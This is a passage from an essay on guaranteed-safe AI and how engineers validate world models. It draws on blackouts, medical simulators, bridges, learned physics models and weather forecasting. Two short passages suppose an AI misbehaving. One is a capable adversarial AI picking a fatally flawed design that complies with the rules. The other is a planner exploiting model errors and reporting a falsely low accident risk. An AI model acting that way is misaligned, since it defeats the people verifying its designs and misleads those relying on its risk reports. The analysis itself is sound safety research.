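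Sceptics reply that the approximations are local. Physicists simplify differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they usually choose the simplification with the help of data from the higher level. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have little hope of predicting the different kinds of ice that form under pressure. On this view, engineers mostly work with measurements of the materials themselves and overbuild to suppress effects they cannot model.

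A recent proof offers some support to both sides. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, rigorously derived the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws for colliding particles, a task the mathematician David Hilbert set in 1900. They first let the number of particles grow while each one shrinks, which leads to Boltzmann's equation for the statistics of a gas. Then they let the rate of collisions grow, which leads to the fluid equations. A 1975 proof of the first step worked only for short times. The result shows that mathematicians can prove a link between two levels of physics, but it concerns a dilute gas of perfectly hard spheres that lose no energy when they collide, which is nothing like water or rubber.

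Much of the disagreement disappears once two claims are separated. Carroll gives good reasons to accept that everything in a braking car depends on known physics, so that nothing in it violates the Core Theory. His argument does not show the second claim, that engineers can derive their models from known physics, such as a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8 from the Core Theory. Engineers obtain μ by testing tyres.

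Level 4 needs the claim about derivation in a stricter form than physicists normally use. A sound abstraction has to allow everything the detailed system can do, so an approximation that is nearly always accurate is not enough. For example, programmers treat a memory chip as a grid of bits that change only when a program writes to them, which is accurate in ordinary use. But in an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of memory over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The programmers' model doesn't allow these flips, so it is not a sound abstraction of the chip.

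A crude abstraction is enough for some specifications, as it was for the tank, but not for the car. A model based on physical laws alone has to allow every tyre and surface that the laws permit, including ones with almost no grip, so nobody can use it to prove that the car stops before the crossing.

Better theorem provers and faster computers would help with the derivation, but they would not determine which tyres the car has or whether there is ice ahead. A level 4 guarantee that the car stops from 30 m/s within 57.6 m would therefore still depend on the measured premise that μ is at least 0.796 wherever the car brakes.

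## How engineers come to trust a plant model

The guarantee for the braking car assumes that the friction coefficient is at least 0.796 wherever the car brakes, which no finite number of tests can establish. Every plant model contains assumptions of this kind, yet engineers rely on such models to certify aircraft, trains and chemical works. They trust the models partly because of testing and partly because they can decide how the plant is built and run.

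### Data can refute a model but not prove it

A false prediction means that something in the model is false, but a model whose predictions come true may still be wrong, because a different model could predict the same results. For example, recordings from a tank with vertical walls look exactly like recordings from a tank that narrows above 1.5 m, as long as the water stays below that height.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz applied this point to computer models of groundwater and other natural systems in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argue that nobody can show such a model to be true. Natural systems are open, so a modeller never knows everything that enters or leaves them. Different sets of parameters can also produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other. Agreement with observations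 can only partly confirm a model. Oreskes and her co-authors therefore object to the word "validation", which to them suggests that a model has permanently passed its tests. Engineers mostly use the word to mean comparing a model with observations.

Control engineers apply the same asymmetry in a calculation called model invalidation, which Roy Smith and John Doyle set out in *Model Validation: A Connection Between Robust Control and Identification* (1992). In robust control, a model is a set of possible plants, defined by a central equation and stated limits on noise and on deviations from the equation. The engineer checks whether any permitted combination of deviation and noise could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data invalidate the model; otherwise, the engineer can conclude only that the model is consistent with that experiment.

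For the 2 m² tank, suppose the model includes a maximum inflow of 0.01 m³ per second and a maximum gauge error of 1 mm. The water can then rise by at most 5 cm in 10 seconds, and because each of the two readings can be off by 1 mm, the recorded rise can be at most 5.2 cm. A recorded rise of 4.9 cm is consistent with the model, but one of 5.6 cm invalidates it. The engineer cannot tell from this calculation whether the cause is a second inlet or a faulty gauge.

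An engineer could make the model consistent with the 5.6 cm reading by allowing gauge errors of 1 cm, but the controller would then have to close the valve about a centimetre earlier. No measurement can invalidate a model that permits every possible disturbance, but such a model is useless for proofs.

### Ranges, recordings and monitors

Since engineers cannot prove a model true, they limit what they claim for it. The simplest limit is a validated range. Engineers list the conditions that affect the plant, such as speed, load and temperature, and perhaps how fast a pilot reacts to an alarm. They test the model across these conditions, record the largest error, and state the range within which the error stayed acceptable. Operating rules or the controller must keep the plant inside that range. Few test programmes can cover every combination of conditions, since six conditions with five values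 each make 15,625 combinations.

The amount of testing also matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate "probably" below one per million miles. This estimate is quite uncertain, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, the developers would need about three million miles without a failure, all in the kind of traffic where the car will later drive.

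A second method, reachset conformance, checks the property that a safety proof needs. Hendrik Roehm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed it for models that mix continuous motion with switching, in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Record the plant's inputs and outputs.
2. Compute the set of all outputs that the model allows for the same inputs.
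3. Check that every recorded output lies inside this set.
4. If one lies outside, widen the model's uncertainty or change its structure, and repeat the safety proof.

The room heater shows why the last step matters. Suppose the engineer lets the leak coefficient range from 0.09 to 0.11 instead of fixing it at 0.1, and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.05 °C. If the air starts at exactly 20 °C with the heater off, the thermometer should read between 18.88 °C and 19.17 °C after half a second. It reads 18.80 °C, so the engineer raises the coefficient's upper limit to 0.12, just enough to include that reading. But with a coefficient of 0.12, the room can cool from 18 °C to 15.96 °C during the two half-second delays, so the proof that it never drops below 16 °C fails. The proof works again if the heater switches on at 18.5 °C instead of 18 °C.

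A safety proof requires the computed set to contain every behavior the plant can produce. The conformance test checks the set only against recorded behavior, so a model that passes can still fail on the next recording.

Monitors continue to compare the plant with its model during operation. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) derives these monitors from the model used in the proof. Before the plant starts, software converts the model into an arithmetic condition on two successive readings and proves that whenever the condition holds, the model allows the change from the first reading to the second. The controller then evaluates the condition in every cycle and switches to a fallback if the condition is false. One kind of monitor checks the controller's commands, and another checks the plant's response.

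For the tank, with exact readings every half second, the condition is that the level rises by at most 0.25 cm between readings. A rise of 0.4 cm means an inflow of 0.016 m³ per second, above the assumed maximum. This flow raises the water by up to 4 cm during the 5 seconds the valve takes to close. If the excess starts when the water is 3 cm below the rim, the alarm comes too late. ModelPlex therefore also provides monitors that look one cycle ahead and allow for disturbances up to a size that, again, someone has to choose.

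Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be open to this kind of checking while the AI system runs. This matters because even a small chance of error in each step accumulates. By their formula, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a proved specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts every half second, with an ε of one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 84% after one day.

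### Building the plant to fit the model

In *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), the computer scientist Edward Lee distinguishes scientists, who look for a model that fits a given thing, from engineers, who often start with a model and build a thing to fit it. If the two don't match, the scientist's model is at fault, but for the engineer the fault is in the thing. This distinction explains much of engineers' confidence in their models.

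Lee's main example is the digital chip. Its designers treat it as a network of switches that all change in step with a clock, although the currents in the silicon vary continuously. The model is accurate because manufacturers have spent decades making silicon behave like it, and they discard chips that don't. Similarly, the tank's owner can keep the model accurate by ordering a valve that closes within 5 seconds, testing it on delivery and replacing it when it slows down.

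Engineers have this power only over parts they can specify, test and reject. An electricity grid contains many such parts, but it also contains millions of appliances and solar panels that belong to other people. Its failures show what happens when engineers control only some of the parts.

### The western US blackout of August 1996

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 megawatts it carried shifted to other lines. About five minutes later, a second line sagged into a tree, a faulty relay disconnected a third, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to shut down because their protective equipment malfunctioned. Power began to swing back and forth between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. About 75 seconds later, the lines between Oregon and California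 disconnected. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes computer simulations of these events. The three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the region. They began with the standard model, which the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC) had assembled from its member utilities' data. With this model, the simulated swings died away and the grid remained stable.

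Engineers describe such swings by their damping, which is positive if each swing is smaller than the last. In the recordings, the damping was about zero at first, then −2.66%, and −7.62% shortly before the break-up. At −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before. The standard model also did not reproduce the steady fall in voltage, and its dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the real one.

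Kosterev and colleagues had to change five things before the simulation matched:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line to southern California with a detailed one, because the real line's controls had reached their limits and added to the swings.
- They included the automatic system that raised output at other dams to replace the lost generators, which put more strain on the remaining lines.
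- They stopped large steam plants from increasing their output at once, since their boilers can take minutes to respond.
- They added the voltage controls of the hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River.
- They replaced a generic formula for electricity demand with a mixture that included motors, because it was a summer Saturday with air conditioners and irrigation pumps running.

Even after the first four changes, the simulated grid had more damping than the real one. With all five changes, the simulated damping went from 0% to −2.62% and then −6.35%. The changes corrected errors in how particular machines responded, how their owners ran them and what customers had switched on, but left the laws of electric circuits as they were.

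The match did not settle what had happened. Engineers at Powertech Labs reproduced the same recordings almost as well with a simpler model of demand and different adjustments elsewhere, according to a review by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). In their model, the direct-current line hardly mattered, and retuning the stabilisers on a few generators would have prevented the swings. Bonneville relied on its own model and set about improving the line's controls. The non-uniqueness that Oreskes and her co-authors describe therefore affected the choice of what to repair. PNNL recommends ruling out physically unrealistic parameters and testing each model against many disturbances, since a model tuned to one disturbance often fails on the next.

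A WSCC working group had found errors in the models before the standard model failed. Swings between Canada and California were sometimes damped much less than the models predicted, while swings between northern California and Arizona were usually damped more. As a result, operators had restricted power flows to guard against a danger that the models exaggerated, and planners had overestimated the safety of heavy imports from Canada. PNNL blames cost-cutting under deregulation for the slow response to the warnings.

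After the blackout, the western council required baseline performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). The model of the whole grid needs checking too. In *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, Allen and Kosterev (2013) describe how engineers choose a real disturbance, reconstruct the state of the grid just before it, simulate what followed and compare the result with the recordings. Allen and Kosterev warn that without regular comparisons, a model becomes less accurate as owners install new equipment and small errors add up.

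Testing power plants does little to improve models of electricity demand, called load models. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), a presentation to an industry group that promotes precise grid measurements, says that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events but can predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Nearly three decades later, on 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarised the official investigation in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which calls the collapse the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

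Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. This caused other plants to disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss of generation at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds.

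Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left almost no margin. Some were set to disconnect at even lower voltages. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and operators had to manually connect the devices that could have lowered the voltage. Many rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also switched off.

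The emergency plans worked as designed. They disconnect customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency, but the threat that day was high voltage, which disconnecting customers can make worse. A verifier could have confirmed that the plans met their specification, and the blackout would still have happened. The trade site Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations that morning, the grid could have withstood the loss of any single component. Instead, it faced a chain of disconnections, each of which made the next more likely.

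As in 1996, there had been warnings. On 22 April, voltages in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes and some customers were disconnected, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an electricity research institute. Two Spanish utilities that own power stations, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. It also notes that one of the two generators scheduled to control voltage in the south-west dropped out the night before the blackout, and that the operator did not replace it. The plan based on the previous day's simulations therefore no longer matched the grid.

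Familiar remedies can also fail when the plant changes. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that operators had followed an established protocol to calm oscillations half an hour before the blackout, and that these measures pushed the voltage up.

Investigators still lack some evidence because some plant owners had no fault records and some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the order of events, according to passages of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Even so, the panel could test explanations with simulations. These showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the stored motion of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

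In 1996 engineers mainly had to correct the model to fit the grid. Most of the panel's recommendations in 2026 would change the grid to make it more predictable, which in Lee's terms is engineering rather than science. They call for generators that respond to voltage, devices that switch automatically, a lower voltage limit and checks on protection settings.

One of the panel's slides is headed "The Power System is governed by Physics". That is true, but physics did not determine the relay settings, the voltage limit in the Spanish rules or the market schedules that made plants change their output quickly. Grids still work nearly all the time. UKERC quotes an estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide, which suggests that operators can usually rely on their models when conditions are familiar.

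### A simulator in place of animal trials

Engineers have come to trust some models that rely very little on fundamental laws. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it. An "artificial pancreas" measures their blood glucose and uses a controller to adjust an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours, so developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by Boris Kovatchev, Marc Breton and colleagues, describes the simulator.

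The simulator does contain balances. Glucose enters the blood from the gut and the liver, and leaves it for the tissues and the kidneys. But no physical law gives the rates, such as how much a given amount of insulin speeds up muscle's uptake of glucose. The developers estimated them from experiments in which 204 people without diabetes ate meals containing chemical tracers, which let researchers follow glucose from different sources separately. They then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes.

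The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) whose parameters vary as they do among real patients. A developer runs a controller on these patients and looks for dangerously low or high glucose. A controller that works on the average patient but harms a few unusual ones fails the test.

The regulator accepted the simulator as a substitute for tests on animals, whose metabolism differs from that of humans, without certifying that the model is true. The simulator serves mainly to reject bad designs. Controllers that pass still go on to a trial in people under medical supervision, where an error in the simulator should come to light.

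The first version of the simulator represented the body's response to very low glucose poorly, and its patients' sensitivity to insulin did not change over the day. Later versions improved both. The simulator's success counts against the claim that only models based on physical law deserve trust. But it shows only that biological regularities stable enough to measure, a wide spread of virtual patients and a supervised next step were together sufficient for one decision. Nobody used the simulator to prove that a controller would never harm a patient.

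### Bridges and adversaries

Dalrymple and colleagues credit theory with the drop in bridge failures, from about a quarter of those built in the 1870s to less than 0.4% per decade. The improvement is surely real, but the early figure is for new bridges, whose defects had not yet shown up. The later one, as they word it, is for bridges in general, and most bridges standing at any time have already survived their first years. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if design had not improved.

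More changed than the theory. In 1847, well before the bad decade, the American engineer Squire Whipple had already published a method for calculating the forces in a truss bridge. Builders later replaced iron with steel, tested their materials, inspected finished bridges and wrote the lessons of each collapse into design rules. The record is evidence for the whole practice, not just the equations. Even at 0.4% per decade, up to one bridge in 2,500 fails each year, a rate that would be far too high for an AI system whose failure could be a catastrophe.

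Critics of guaranteed-safe AI raise the more basic objection that the rules for bridges work for designers who want the bridge to stand, but nobody has tested them against a designer who follows every rule and wants it to fall. Suppose that one in 10,000 compliant designs has a fatal flaw. Honest engineers will rarely produce one, but an AI system that examines a million compliant designs will come across about 100, and if it is looking for flaws, it can choose the worst.

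The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows that such gaps exist even without an adversary. Its designers calculated the steady pressure of the wind and made the bridge strong enough for winds far stronger than any it experienced. But they made the deck unusually slender, with girders 2.4 m deep on a main span of 853 m. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 65 km/h set the deck twisting until it broke apart. The accepted calculations left out how a moving deck changes the wind's forces on it.

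Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI agree that today's engineering rules would not withstand a capable adversary, and they see this as the reason to use proofs. Tests only sample an attacker's options, whereas a proof can cover every option in a specified class, though only as the model represents them. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have passed a proof for every wind speed up to 200 km/h if the model had included wind only as a steady pressure.

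## Do learned world models obey physical law?

The engineers in the previous sections wrote down equations and filled in the numbers from measurements. Many AI developers instead train a neural network on recordings of a system until it predicts what comes next, and then use the network as the model. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale this is level 1, a trained black-box simulator. If a network given enough data also learned the conservation laws, people could trust it outside that data for the same reasons they trust a plant model. Researchers have tested this on planets, balls and molecules, where they already know the laws and can check whether a network follows them.

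### A different law of gravity for each sample

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rule predicts where a planet will be, but it does not explain why or apply to a falling stone. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that covers both. The force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler also learns Newton's law.

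They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

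Next they trained the network further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. This should have been easy if the network already represented masses and distances, because a short formula gives the force from them. The team then looked for the formula behind the network's forces using symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of simulated solar systems gave five different equations. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

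The new solar systems had the same range of masses and orbits as the training data, so only the task was new. New tasks matter for safety too, because a specification may limit the load on a part even though the network has only learned to predict the part's position.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had retained enough information to predict legal moves, but not all the facts about the position.

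Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with arbitrary labels, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers, on a simpler set of orbits with one planet and a fixed star. They also added noise to the training data so the network would learn to correct small errors.

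Then they varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

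A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's force, but the researchers limited its input to two positions because they already knew that the law needs no more. The network given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer selecting for accuracy would have chosen that network, which relied on ellipses.

The choice would matter if something disturbed the orbit. Suppose a rocket engine suddenly raises the speed of a body on a circular orbit by 42%. This exceeds the escape speed, which is √2 times the original speed, so the body leaves the star for good. Most of the last 100 positions are now misleading because they lie on the old circle, but Newton's law needs only the latest two. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model has to learn the mechanism to predict unfamiliar cases like this.

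### Balls that roll too high

Video generators produce short videos from a picture or a written prompt, and some developers hope to use them as world models for robots and cars. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the easiest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speed, and must continue the video.

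For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest generator in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since the team's method of measuring velocities has an error of 0.010 even on the original films. Outside the training range, the generator's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. When the training set for a medium-sized generator grew from 30,000 films to 300,000, that error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, but with 3 million films it rose to 0.358.

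When the generator had trained only on films of slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed drifted towards one of those speeds, although no force acted on it. When the training films showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes turned round mid-film. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", because the generator imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule.

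The generator did much better on cases surrounded by training data. When the team narrowed the gap between slow and fast balls, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In films with several kinds of object, raising the number of combinations in the training data from 6 to 60 cut the share of films of new combinations that were implausible from 67% to 10%. With enough variety in the training data, a developer can make many unfamiliar cases familiar, whereas the mass balance for a tank applies to new cases without it.

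Kang's generators were small, and today's commercial ones learn from far more video. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, tested nine of these with more than 5,000 films. One of their tests uses conservation of energy. If a ball starts from rest at height h₀ and rolls without friction, its speed v at height h satisfies

v² = 2g(h₀ − h)

where g stands for gravity, slightly reduced because part of the energy goes into spinning the ball. Above h₀ the right-hand side is negative, so the ball cannot get there. In the generated films, balls rolled over 43 of the 49 barriers that were higher than their starting point.

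The strength of gravity also depended on the length of the film. Some generators stretched the same event to fill the time available, and in three of them gravity appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in a 3-second film than in an 8-second one. When the prompt mentioned that the ball would end up in a tray, six of seven generators showed it reaching the tray in at least 98% of the films. To find out how often the ball should have arrived, the team took the ball's position and speed partway through each film and let a physics simulator continue from there. In the simulator, balls reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often. If a robot's planning software prompted such a generator to show the robot carrying a glass safely across a room, the film might show success because the prompt mentioned it.

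*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six generators on a wider range of scenes. The generators scored between 55.1 and 96.8 out of 100 for following instructions, but only 18.7 to 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), which covers eight generators and 40 tasks, also found a gap between smooth motion and correct physics.

These errors are easy to miss by watching. When Chen and colleagues had an AI model judge the physics of the films by eye, it gave full marks in 73.7% of cases, and its scores correlated at only 0.14 with those of trained human raters. Scores based on measured positions and speeds correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' scores. Some physical tests are nonetheless simple. *Principia* (2026), another set of tests, includes a check that two objects released together from the same height land together, which requires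 no knowledge of the scene's scale or the strength of gravity.

### Forces that create energy

Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this many times. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces but takes a lot of computing time, so chemists now train neural networks to reproduce its results. The usual network outputs the potential energy V of the whole arrangement of atoms, and the software obtains the force on each atom from the slope of V:

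F = −∂V/∂x

The sum of kinetic and potential energy then stays constant, as it does for the mass on a spring in the section on conservation laws. Some newer networks output the forces directly, without computing the slope. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that computing the slope typically makes a network two to three times slower to run.

Forces that a network predicts directly may not be the slope of any energy function. In a real molecule, the forces do no net work on an atom that moves around a closed loop, but with directly predicted forces the atom can return with more energy than it started with.

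The spring example shows how a small error can grow. The 2 kg mass on a spring of 50 newtons per metre can move in a circle of radius 0.1 m around its resting position, with a speed of 0.5 m/s and a total energy of 0.5 joules. The spring then pulls it inward with 5 newtons. If a network predicts this pull exactly but adds a sideways push 1% as strong, 0.05 newtons in the direction of motion, the push adds 0.031 joules over one lap of 0.63 m, or about 6% of the total. The energy doubles in about 14 seconds and keeps growing. The mass in the network's prediction eventually passes any fixed distance, including the limit that the energy argument proved for the real mass.

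An accuracy test might not reveal the problem, since a 1% error in the force looks excellent. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that networks that predict forces directly sometimes have lower errors on standard tests than networks that conserve energy. Direct prediction leaves more freedom to fit the data because the forces do not have to be consistent with an energy function.

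Bigi and colleagues found that using direct forces causes practical problems. A program that searches for a molecule's most stable shape follows the forces until they vanish, but direct forces can send the search round a loop forever. Simulations of moving molecules can also become unstable. More training data does not easily fix these problems. Developers can teach a network that a molecule behaves the same way when turned by showing it rotated copies of each example, but there is no similar trick for energy conservation, because it concerns how the forces change from one arrangement of atoms to the next.

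Chemists often use a thermostat, which corrects the atoms' speeds to keep the simulated temperature constant. This can hide a small energy error, but according to *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026), it also makes the simulation less efficient at exploring the possible arrangements of the atoms. The same paper reports that drift and runaway instabilities limit direct forces to simulations too short for realistic use.

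*ADAPT* (2025) gives up strict energy conservation and reports better results than the leading alternatives on the tests it targets. It argues that accurate direct forces may keep the energy drift small enough in some simulations. Bigi and colleagues themselves recommend a compromise, using direct forces at most steps and regularly correcting them with forces derived from an energy. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops this approach further. The compromise works because energy conservation is an exact law that chemists can correct their simulations towards.

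### What built-in conservation guarantees

Developers can build a conservation law into a network's structure instead of relying on training to produce it. One way is to derive forces from an energy function that the network learns, which guarantees conservation even if that function is wrong.

The same idea works for the tank that must not overflow. A network trained to output the next water level could add water from nowhere. A better design has the network output only the outflow q, and calculates the level from the mass balance:

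dh/dt = (q_in − q) / A

If the software also prevents q from being negative, the level in the model can rise by at most 2.5 cm in the 5 seconds the valve takes to close. This is the same bound as before, and it holds for every value the network might output, even before training. A verifier can therefore prove it without examining how the network works.

Such a guarantee covers only what follows from the law. The model's estimate of how fast the tank drains still depends on data, just as an engineer's would depend on measuring the hole. If the tank has a leak that the designers left out of the water balance, the model will conserve water and still predict the wrong level.

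A network can also conserve the wrong energy. Suppose the 2 kg mass passes its resting position at 0.5 m/s, so its energy is 0.25 joules. If the network has learned a stiffness of 60 newtons per metre instead of the true 50, a proof about the model will show that the mass never moves more than √(0.5/60) m, or 9.1 cm, from that position. The real mass reaches 10 cm. The model's energy is exactly constant, so checking for conservation would not reveal the mistake.

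Computers add their own errors because they move atoms in steps rather than continuously. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) notes that a simulation also needs a suitable step size and method of calculation to keep the energy from drifting. Drift also depends on training. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), the energy drifted by only thousandths of a millielectronvolt per atom per picosecond with a fully trained network for silicon, but over a hundred times more with an undertrained network of the same architecture.

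A video network outputs pixels rather than forces, so it has no obvious energy to differentiate. *IMPACT* (2026) instead calculates a ball's path and bounces with explicit equations, then steers the generator towards the result. In 100 collision scenes, this made the videos more physically plausible than those of competing systems. But the calculated path only guides the generator, so a video can still depart from it.

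In all of these designs, the law comes from people who already knew it. Training supplies the parts that engineers would otherwise measure.

### Weather forecasts and trust from daily checks

Weather forecasting is a strong counterexample to the idea, suggested by the results so far, that a model without built-in laws should not be trusted. Traditional forecasting models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid that covers the Earth. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, contains none of these equations and learned instead from weather records for 1979 to 2017. In a comparison its developers published in 2023, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

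That physics-based forecast comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has had its own learned model in daily operation since February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA introduced learned global models in December 2025. Both still run their physics-based models.

Forecasters have good reasons to rely on the learned models, even without knowing whether the networks have learned physical laws. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast twice a day gets 730 tests a year at every weather station, and it knows within ten days how well each forecast did. It can run the old and new models on the same days, see where each does better, and go back to the old one if the new one gets worse. Individual mistakes usually do little harm. The atmosphere does not react to forecasts, so last year's scores are evidence about how the model will do next year.

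GraphCast still relies on physics indirectly. ECMWF produced the training data by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in values where measurements are missing. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that forecasters usually produce in the same way.

Daily checks mostly test a model on ordinary weather. If heatwaves of a given severity strike a city once in 50 years on average, there is a 90% chance that none will occur during five years of testing (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Forecasters can partly make up for this by pooling results from many cities. But when a heatwave breaks a city's record, the model's training data contains no such temperatures for that city.

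In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to predict temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. All three learned models date from 2022 or 2023, so newer ones may do better.

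A 2025 experiment by Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggests that the missing data is the cause. When they removed all strong tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data, the model forecast the strongest ones as weaker storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Kang's generators likewise did well only when the training data contained similar cases.

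*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes physics-based simulators, whose equations are valid under conditions that can be stated, from learned ones, which depend on assumptions about their data and how well they generalise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a fixed training set may never include the most important events, such as safety-critical failures.

An AI system that plans with a learned model faces a further problem that weather forecasters do not. Forecasters cannot choose the weather, but a planner chooses its actions, and it will tend to choose those that the model's errors make look better than they are. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that each carry a true 5% risk of an accident, and the model's estimates of this risk have random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will typically be about 1.8%. The planner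 will pick that plan and report its risk as 1.8%, although the true risk is 5% and the model's estimates are correct on average.

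## Economies: exact accounts, unstable behaviour

Developers can build conservation of mass into a learned model of a tank because physicists already know the law. For a model of an economy, the closest equivalent is bookkeeping. Every payment leaves one account and enters another, so economists can track money much as engineers track water. But the accounts balance whatever people decide to do, so economists have to predict those decisions by other means.

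### Accounts for a whole economy

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears at least twice. When a household buys a bicycle for €500, its bank balance falls by €500 and the shop's rises by €500. Stock-flow consistent models apply the same rule to whole sectors of an economy. Every flow of money has a source and a destination, and any gap between a sector's income and its spending changes a stock, such as its deposits or its debts.

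A simple model economy has only households, firms and a government. Firms pay out everything they earn as wages, and households pay a fixed tax of 15 billion euros a year. In the first year, the government buys goods for 20 billion and households buy goods for 80 billion, so firms earn 100 billion and pay it all in wages. After tax and purchases, households have 5 billion left, which they save. The government spends 5 billion more than it collects, so it borrows that amount. The balances of households, firms and the government are 5, 0 and −5 billion, which add up to zero.

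The next year the government raises its purchases to 30 billion and leaves the tax unchanged. The result depends on how households react (all figures are in billions of euros):

| Households' reaction | Consumption | Total income | Household saving | Government deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They spend as much as before | 80 | 110 | 15 | 15 |
| They spend half of any extra income | 90 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
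| They expect higher taxes later and spend 10 less | 70 | 100 | 15 | 15 |

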